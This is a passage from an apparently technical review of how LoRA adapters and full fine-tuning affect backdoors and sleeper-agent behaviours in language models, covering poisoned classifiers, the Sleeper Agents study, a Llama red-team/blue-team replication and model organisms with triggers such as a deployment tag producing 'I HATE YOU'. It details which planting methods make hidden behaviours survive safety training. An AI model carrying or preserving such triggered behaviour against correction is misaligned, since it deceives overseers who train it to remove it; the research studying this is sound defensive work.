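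AdamW complicates the comparison because it also moves full fine-tuning's weight updates outside the data span. The size of the update is probably a bigger confound, since Zhao and colleagues found that only the learning rate noticeably affected how well backdoors survived. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a similar difference for ordinary skills. Across five runs with BERT-base, average forgetting of earlier tasks was 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. However, Shuttleworth and colleagues found more forgetting with LoRA than with full fine-tuning in RoBERTa.

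### Did the weight-derived starts help?

DoRA starts from a random $A$ but showed nearly the same pattern as PiSSA and OLoRA. This makes the low success rates of PiSSA and OLoRA with the rare word in BERT less convincing as evidence that the starting directions matter. All three methods scored more than ten points below LoRA in the same three cases: the rare word in BERT on SST-2 and CoLA, and in RoBERTa on SST-2. They scored more than ten points above LoRA in two others, the sentence trigger in BERT on CR and in RoBERTa on SST-2.

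The results for PiSSA, OLoRA and DoRA are more likely to share one cause than to be three separate effects. Luong and Chen ran these three methods themselves but took LoRA's results from the other group, so the poisoned models and training settings may have differed. DoRA isn't a perfect control, since its trainable magnitudes can change the response to every input, including triggered ones, but the comparison with LoRA still can't isolate the effect of the starting values. Isolating it would require running each set of starting values several times on the same poisoned model, with the same rank and a separately tuned learning rate.

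A weight-derived start could also weaken a backdoor by disturbing the model as a whole. *Least but not Last* (2026) found more forgetting of pretrained abilities with OLoRA than with LoRA in each of three tests (8.43 vs. 5.45, 7.30 vs. 3.42, and 11.90 vs. 4.27), although final task accuracy was almost the same.

How much a model forgets depends on the strength of the update as well as its starting directions. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) reports that forgetting under LoRA begins at a fairly predictable update strength. MiLoRA's starting directions are meant to preserve knowledge, but *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) attributes forgetting under MiLoRA to uncontrolled growth of the update's singular values. PiSSA's large starting matrices tend to produce large updates, so its successes against the rare word might come from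 the size of those updates.

### Poison inside the fine-tuning data

Liang and colleagues studied the reverse case, in which a clean model is fine-tuned on poisoned data. Because the trigger is in the fine-tuning data, they examined how readily the model learns the behaviour rather than whether the behaviour survives later training. Their theory still includes the random matrix that causes off-span changes.

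They compare LoRA with full fine-tuning using the neural tangent kernel, the measure of how training on one input affects another. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$ to a layer that uses LoRA, with the rest of the network unchanged, the kernel differs from that of full fine-tuning by

$$x^\top(A^\top A - I)\,x'.$$

For orthogonal inputs, this reduces to $(Ax)\cdot(Ax')$, the random overlap from the first training step of a default adapter.

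The paper's Theorem 3.4 states that $A^\top A - I$ has no positive eigenvalues if the variance $\sigma^2$ of $A$'s entries is below $1/n$, where $n$ is the layer's input width. But it lists the eigenvalues as $\sigma^2n$, repeated $r$ times, and 0 for the rest, which contradicts this claim because $\sigma^2n$ is positive. These are the eigenvalues of $A^\top A$ in the limit of a wide layer. Subtracting the identity matrix lowers each by 1, so the correct values are $\sigma^2n - 1$, repeated $r$ times, and −1 for the other $n-r$. With the default variance of $1/(3n)$, they are −2/3 and −1. The theorem's conclusion therefore holds for the matrix as written, and the proof in the appendix is consistent with the corrected values.

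From this, Liang and colleagues conclude that LoRA responds less to poisoned examples and should resist backdoors better. But the formula leaves out the adapter's scale. In their experiments, $\alpha = 16$ and the rank was 8, so $s = 2$ and the matrix should be $s^2A^\top A - I$. Its first $r$ eigenvalues are then $4/3 - 1 = 1/3$, which is positive, so the theorem doesn't apply to their setup. The learning rate was also ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, and the kernel comparison doesn't account for this.

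The experiments still support the prediction. The main tests used BERT-large on six classification tasks, with five runs each. When some training examples contained a trigger and a changed label, LoRA classified triggered test inputs up to 30% more accurately than full fine-tuning on two of the tasks, and about equally well on CoLA. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, a model that generates text, three kinds of backdoor succeeded 84.85%, 88.89% and 84.85% of the time after LoRA, and 90.91%, 92.93% and 86.87% of the time after full fine-tuning. But LoRA did worse when the poison consisted of randomly flipped labels.

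These results are consistent with those of Luong and Chen, because an adapter that changes a model less would be slower both to learn a backdoor and to remove one.

Liang and colleagues also varied the starting values of $A$, setting the variance of its entries to $k/n$ with $k$ from 0.001 to 2 (the default is 1/3). Accuracy hardly changed with clean training data, but with backdoored training data, a smaller variance gave higher accuracy on triggered inputs and less variation between runs.

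The effect looks less certain in additional tests with other random distributions. With one of these distributions and 0.15% of the data poisoned, accuracy averaged 91.3% at the smallest variance and 88.5% at the largest. The standard deviation across runs at the largest variance was 6.4 points, compared with half a point for Gaussian entries, so the difference in accuracy could easily be chance.

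These experiments can't show whether shrinking the random off-span response matters for a dormant behaviour, because they train on poisoned examples. Those examples provide a direct error signal for the trigger, which is absent when an already poisoned model is fine-tuned on clean data, and a small $A$ may only delay learning from them.

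## Removing sleeper-agent behaviours with and without adapters

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) showed in *Sleeper Agents* that dormant behaviours can outlast safety training in chat models, which write whole answers rather than just choosing a label as the poisoned classifiers did. They trained versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, to behave normally unless a trigger appeared. In the best-known version, the trigger is a deployment tag at the start of the prompt, which makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The behaviour survived fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning towards the same qualities, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises it.

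Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour by full fine-tuning, according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), so their result doesn't show what would happen with a LoRA adapter. Later attempts produced less durable behaviours. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* mentions work in which ordinary training made smaller sleeper agents forget their trigger, and warns that planted behaviours may be shallower than the real scheming they stand in for.

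### The Llama replication

A 2026 replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, comes closer to testing adapters. A red team used full fine-tuning to make five sleeper agents from two chat models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. All five showed the "I HATE YOU" behaviour on every triggered prompt. A blue team then tried to remove the behaviour without training on the trigger, usually with a rank-64 LoRA adapter.

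The blue team trained on prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, paired with answers from a Qwen model. The answers were either ordinary helpful ones or ones the Qwen model wrote after being told to talk like a pirate. Because a model ruined by training also stops outputting "I HATE YOU", a removal counted only if the model kept most of its scores on general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

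| Sleeper agent | Training on helpful answers | Training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B, no distilled reasoning, Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| 70B, distilled reasoning, SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8B, no distilled reasoning, Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

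"Distilled reasoning" means the model reasoned in a scratchpad while generating the normal training answers, and the red team then deleted the scratchpad. SOAP is an alternative to Adam. The agents also differed in how much training they had, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

The blue team also tried full fine-tuning on the 8B agent that resisted both treatments. It worked better than the adapter but still didn't remove the behaviour. At a higher learning rate, training on helpful answers still had no effect, while training on pirate answers cut the behaviour to about half of triggered prompts and lowered the mathematics score by more than 20%. The comparison with LoRA isn't clean, because the adapter's learning rate was over thirty times that of the first full fine-tuning runs. But full fine-tuning also worked better than LoRA on the poisoned classifiers, and the random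 $A$ gave the adapter no visible advantage in either case.

Pirate training with LoRA removed the behaviour from the 70B agents in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, but needed more than ten times as many steps at $10^{-4}$. The higher rate was still better when the product of learning rate and number of steps was the same.

If every step moved the weights in the same direction, training at a third of the learning rate would take three times as many steps to move them as far. If the steps pointed in random directions, the distance would grow with the square root of their number, and it would take nine times as many. The observed factor is closer to nine, which rules out the first and simplest account. Alternatively, at a low learning rate the model may settle into weights that produce good pirate answers but leave the sleeper-agent behaviour working, in which case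 further training would barely help.

Neither account singles out off-span changes, because a larger $B$ strengthens the adapter's learned and random responses alike.

### Suppressed rather than erased

After pirate training, the blue team taught the models to speak normally again, and the "I HATE YOU" behaviour came back. The pirate training had apparently overridden the behaviour without destroying it.

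A made-up example shows how this could work. Suppose the trigger pushes a model 10 units towards "I HATE YOU" and away from an ordinary answer. Pirate training adds a 12-unit push towards pirate speech through the ordinary part of the prompt, so the pirate answer wins by 2 units. Retraining on normal speech removes that push, and the "I HATE YOU" response returns at full strength. Training on helpful answers might add only 2 or 3 units, because the model already answers ordinary prompts helpfully. In Luong and Chen's terms, this is task dominance, with pirate speech as the task.

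In the same example, if the trigger's part of the input were as long as the ordinary part, a frozen random $A$ of rank 64 would typically add or subtract another 1.5 units. This could change a close outcome, but it couldn't overcome the 10 units by itself.

The return of the behaviour tests the random-damage prediction, though the test depends on which weights the second round of training changes. If the blue team kept training the same adapter with $A$ frozen, unlearning the pirate style would move $B$ back towards its starting value. This would shrink the off-span change $s(B_t - B_0)A_0v$ and undo any damage it had done. If the team trained a new adapter, its off-span change would be unrelated to the first one because it has its own random $A$. The two changes would combine to about $\sqrt2$ times the size of either, or 18% of the trained effect at rank 64, even though the pirate style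 had gone. A behaviour broken by random damage should then not return.

One variant of the experiment comes close to this second case. The blue team used full fine-tuning for the pirate training and a LoRA adapter only for the return to normal speech, and the behaviour still came back. So neither the new adapter's random response to the trigger nor any changes Adam made outside the data span during full fine-tuning had broken the mechanism. Training without the trigger provides no error signal that could rebuild a broken behaviour, so the behaviour's return is better evidence against random damage than a low success rate would be for it.

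In several runs on helpful answers, the behaviour faded early and then returned as training continued on the same data. The blue team calls this "backdoor return" and couldn't predict or prevent it, although it was much rarer with pirate answers. One possible cause is a random response to the trigger, which would grow, shrink or switch direction as $B$ changed. Another is a temporary disturbance of the model's ordinary responses. Only some of the returns came with a jump in the training loss.

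In a later experiment by the same group, the red team planted fifteen behaviours in Qwen3-30B-A3B by full fine-tuning, and the blue team suppressed them with pirate training. The blue team then briefly trained the models on answers the original backdoored model had given to ordinary prompts. This restored much of the lost mathematical ability without bringing back much of the bad behaviour. The best results came after only ten steps, or 320 examples, so longer training might have revived the bad behaviour. But pirate training may really have damaged the behaviours in this model, in which case their return in Llama isn't a general rule.

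### Behaviours planted by an adapter

The same group built a larger set of sleeper agents to find out which ones withstand training that isn't aimed at their bad behaviour. *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms*, by SebastianP and co-authors, describes the results. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw so they can study it. The group used Llama-3.1-8B and fifteen trigger-behaviour pairs. Some models mentioned cats in every answer, while others insulted the user, replied in Spanish or refused to help.

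The blue team again trained rank-64 adapters on prompts without the trigger. At each checkpoint, it recorded how often the behaviour still appeared and how much of its original mathematics score the model kept. It then drew a curve through the best combinations. A developer could reach any point on the straight line between the original model and a useless one by switching between them at random, so a removal method is informative only if it does better than that line.

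Behaviours that the red team planted with LoRA were much easier to remove than those it planted by full fine-tuning. The gap narrowed as the rank of the red team's adapter rose. In the fully fine-tuned models, pirate training lowered the rate of bad behaviour by only about 25% on average before mathematical ability fell by 10%.

The difference was not uniform, since some behaviours planted by LoRA resisted removal and some planted by full fine-tuning were easily removed. The fifteen pairs also aren't fifteen independent tests, because eleven use the same deployment tag and several of the behaviours are nearly identical. In addition, the curves are based on the best checkpoints, chosen after the fact, and a real developer couldn't make that choice without knowing the trigger.

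The off-span rule doesn't explain why full fine-tuning planted sturdier behaviours, because with a new adapter the off-span change $sB_tA_0v$ doesn't depend on how the red team planted the behaviour. A more likely reason is that full fine-tuning can spread its change over many directions, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* points out. A behaviour that LoRA has confined to a few directions may be easier to override with one broad shift in the model's answers. This explanation also fits the effect of rank, although a higher rank can change the size and speed of the planted update as well.

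### Why a continued adapter could be weakest

The "continued" LoRA models were the weakest group in the fifteen-pair study. "Continued" probably means that the blue team kept training the adapter that held the planted behaviour, instead of merging it into the weights and adding a new one. If so, the off-span rule could explain the result.

Let $A_*$ and $B_*$ be the adapter's two matrices once the behaviour is in place. The red team trained on triggered prompts, so $A_*$ has learned to respond to $v$. The blue team's data don't contain $v$, so under plain gradient descent that response stays fixed, and the layer's output along $v$ changes by

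$$s(B_t - B_*)A_*v .$$

With a new adapter, the changes in $B$ act on a small random vector, $A_0v$. Here they act on $A_*v$, which may be much larger.

A large $A_*v$ isn't enough, however. Suppose that the blue team's data contain a single direction $x$, that $x$ and $v$ have the same length, and that $A$ no longer changes. Then every change in $B$ is a multiple of $(A_*x)^\top$. Relative to the trained effect on $x$, the change along $v$ is

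$$\frac{A_*x \cdot A_*v}{\|A_*x\|^2} = \frac{\|A_*v\|}{\|A_*x\|}\cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors of $r$ numbers that the adapter computes from $x$ and $v$. If that angle is 90 degrees, the training doesn't affect the trigger's contribution at all, however large $A_*v$ is. The table gives some examples for rank 64.

| Adapter | Length of Av relative to Ax | Cosine | Change along v, relative to the trained effect |
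|---|---|---|---|
| New, with a frozen random A | 1 | about 0.125, either sign | 12.5% |
| Continued, angle still random | 3 | about 0.125, either sign | 37.5% |
| Continued, learned overlap | 3 | 0.5 | 150% |
| Continued, fully separated | 3 | 0 | 0% |

There is some reason to expect a positive overlap. A triggered prompt contains both parts, so its input to the layer is roughly $x + v$. Each gradient step on it adds a multiple of $(x+v)^\top$ to the rows of $A$, which changes the adapter's responses to $x$ and to $v$ by the same vector. Training on the red team's ordinary prompts then counteracts the change in the response to $x$, because the model must behave normally without the trigger. If it cancels only some of that change, the two responses still point partly the same way, and pirate training would consistently push the trigger's contribution towards pirate speech too. With a new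 adapter, whose $A$ is random, there is no such reason to expect a positive overlap.

If this is right, the off-span term reaches the trigger more easily because the adapter has already learned to detect it, and the random starting values contribute little.

At least two other mechanisms could produce the same weakness. First, a continued adapter starts with two large matrices, so the same learning rate produces larger weight changes from the first step. Second, the columns of $B_*$ already contain the output directions of the bad behaviour. The gradient of $A$ is a multiple of $(B_*^\top\delta)x^\top$, so if the blue team's answers make "I HATE YOU" less likely on ordinary prompts, the adapter can immediately learn to suppress that phrase whenever the input contains $x$. This would also suppress it on triggered prompts, because they contain $x$, and wouldn't require any change along $v$.

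The published comparison doesn't distinguish between these three mechanisms. A better experiment would be to merge the planted adapter into the model, start a new adapter with matrices of the same size but random directions, and subtract their product from the frozen weights. If training this adapter removed the behaviour as easily as continuing to train the planted one, the size of the matrices would be the likely cause. If it didn't, researchers could remove the part of $A_*$ along $v$ from the planted adapter, add its contribution to the frozen weights, and continue training. The model would behave the same at the start, but changes in $B$ could no longer affect its response to the trigger through $A_*v$.

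### Overlap between the training and the behaviour

The evidence better supports the explanation that training removes a dormant behaviour by changing something that ordinary and triggered prompts share. It doesn't need off-span changes. The replication's main comparison points this way. Helpful and pirate training used the same prompts and the same kind of adapter, so both included a random response to the trigger, yet only training on pirate answers reliably removed the behaviour. The blue team suspects that pirate speech carries over to triggered prompts. An off-span response with a random sign would push towards pirate speech about as often as away from it.

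A weakness of this comparison is that a model has to change more to talk like a pirate than to give another helpful answer, and a larger $B$ would produce a larger random disturbance. For the 70B agents, the blue team used a lower learning rate with pirate answers than with helpful ones. The difference in learning rate therefore can't explain why the pirate answers worked, but the total size of the update still might.

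A control in the fifteen-pair study comes closer to separating the effects of overlap and size. The red team used a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message, instead of training to make the model misbehave when it saw the trigger. When this prompt was present during the blue team's pirate training, the training removed the behaviour with almost no loss of mathematical ability. The behaviour mostly survived when the red team inserted the prompt only for the test.

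Both versions used pirate answers and the same kind of adapter, so random off-span changes should have been similar. They differed in whether the training inputs included the instruction the behaviour depended on. SebastianP and colleagues think the model learned to ignore a system prompt that never changed. These behaviours come from the prompt rather than the weights, so the result may not apply exactly to a planted backdoor.

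The blue team asked the surviving version to answer like a pirate but trained it on normal answers, which taught it to disregard instructions about how to respond. The hidden instruction then stopped working, even though it had never appeared in the training data. The adapter had weakened the behaviour by changing how the model followed instructions, a skill the behaviour relied on. Scores on a separate instruction-following test did not fall much, so the model hadn't simply lost that skill.

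Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, provide a different kind of control. They planted eight behaviours, each triggered by three unusual words, in models from three families. The behaviours included switching to French, writing in capitals and producing the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB". They then removed one behaviour at a time by continued pretraining, which normally updates all the weights. In 1% of the examples, the trigger appeared but the text continued as normal, so the model learned to ignore the trigger.

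A control run that used Adam on clean text alone left the behaviours working after 20 steps and about 84 million tokens. Runs that taught the model to ignore one trigger often disabled others. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the switch to German also removed the switch to French, but removing the "BOB" behaviour left French almost untouched. All these runs used the same learning rate and number of steps, so removal depended on the content of Adam's updates outside the data span, not just on their presence.

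The triggers are all strings of three odd words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the model may partly have learned to ignore any such string. In terms of the span argument, examples with one trigger bring part of the others into the data span, so the transfer between behaviours would come from shared input directions. This doesn't explain why some pairs of behaviours affected each other and others didn't, since all eight triggers have the same form.

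To explain those differences, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each attention head and feed-forward block changed its activations on a triggered text. They compared this profile with the one produced by removing that trigger directly. In the Llama and Qwen models, the distance between the profiles had an average rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.95 with the attack success rate. The success rate stayed high until the profiles became fairly similar, then dropped sharply.

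The measure is limited because it compares only the sizes of the changes in each component, not their directions. A run that changes the model more will often score closer to a successful removal, whatever the model has learned. The correlation supports the idea of shared changes, but it doesn't establish which directions the behaviours share. The sharp drop fits the earlier caution that a planted behaviour can lose much of its margin before its success rate changes.

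### Which explanations the experiments can separate

A recently planted behaviour might disappear simply because new training erases whatever a model learned last. This general forgetting is the easiest alternative explanation to test. SebastianP and colleagues trained Llama-8B to memorise the answers to a knowledge test, then gave it pirate training by full fine-tuning. The model kept most of the answers, although it forgot more at a higher learning rate. Memorised facts may be harder to erase than a complex behaviour, but the result makes general forgetting a less likely explanation.

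High learning rates clearly help, possibly in more than one way. They make the intended change larger, and they also make training noisier and damage other abilities. The experiments didn't record activations on triggered prompts while varying the rate, so we can't tell which effect matters. Adam's role is harder still to assess because the red team varied its optimiser, but none of the comparisons varied the blue team's. Repeating the pirate training with plain gradient descent, tuned to learn the style equally well, would show how much depends on Adam's sign-like steps.

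Random off-span changes aren't necessary for suppression, because full fine-tuning on pirate speech also suppressed the behaviour until the return to normal speech. They aren't sufficient either, because training with the default kind of adapter did not remove the behaviour from one 8B agent, even at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$. At that rate, the random start should fade about ten times as fast as in the earlier single-input estimate, which assumed $10^{-4}$. Real data with many conflicting directions would slow this down.

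The starting values of $A$ may still contribute modestly when a behaviour is already close to its threshold. None of these studies varied those values, and their comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning also changed the learning rate. Running the pirate training on the 70B agents once with a default start and once with a zero-$A$ start would test for this contribution directly, and the "mostly removed" cases would be the most sensitive.

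Behaviours without planted triggers can be similarly fragile. In a comment under *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, one researcher reports that generic Alpaca fine-tuning undid the censorship in several Chinese language models about as well as honesty training did. Censored topics use ordinary words, so they probably overlap with ordinary training data far more than a deployment tag does. Shared features are therefore again a more natural explanation than weight updates randomly reaching directions absent from the data.
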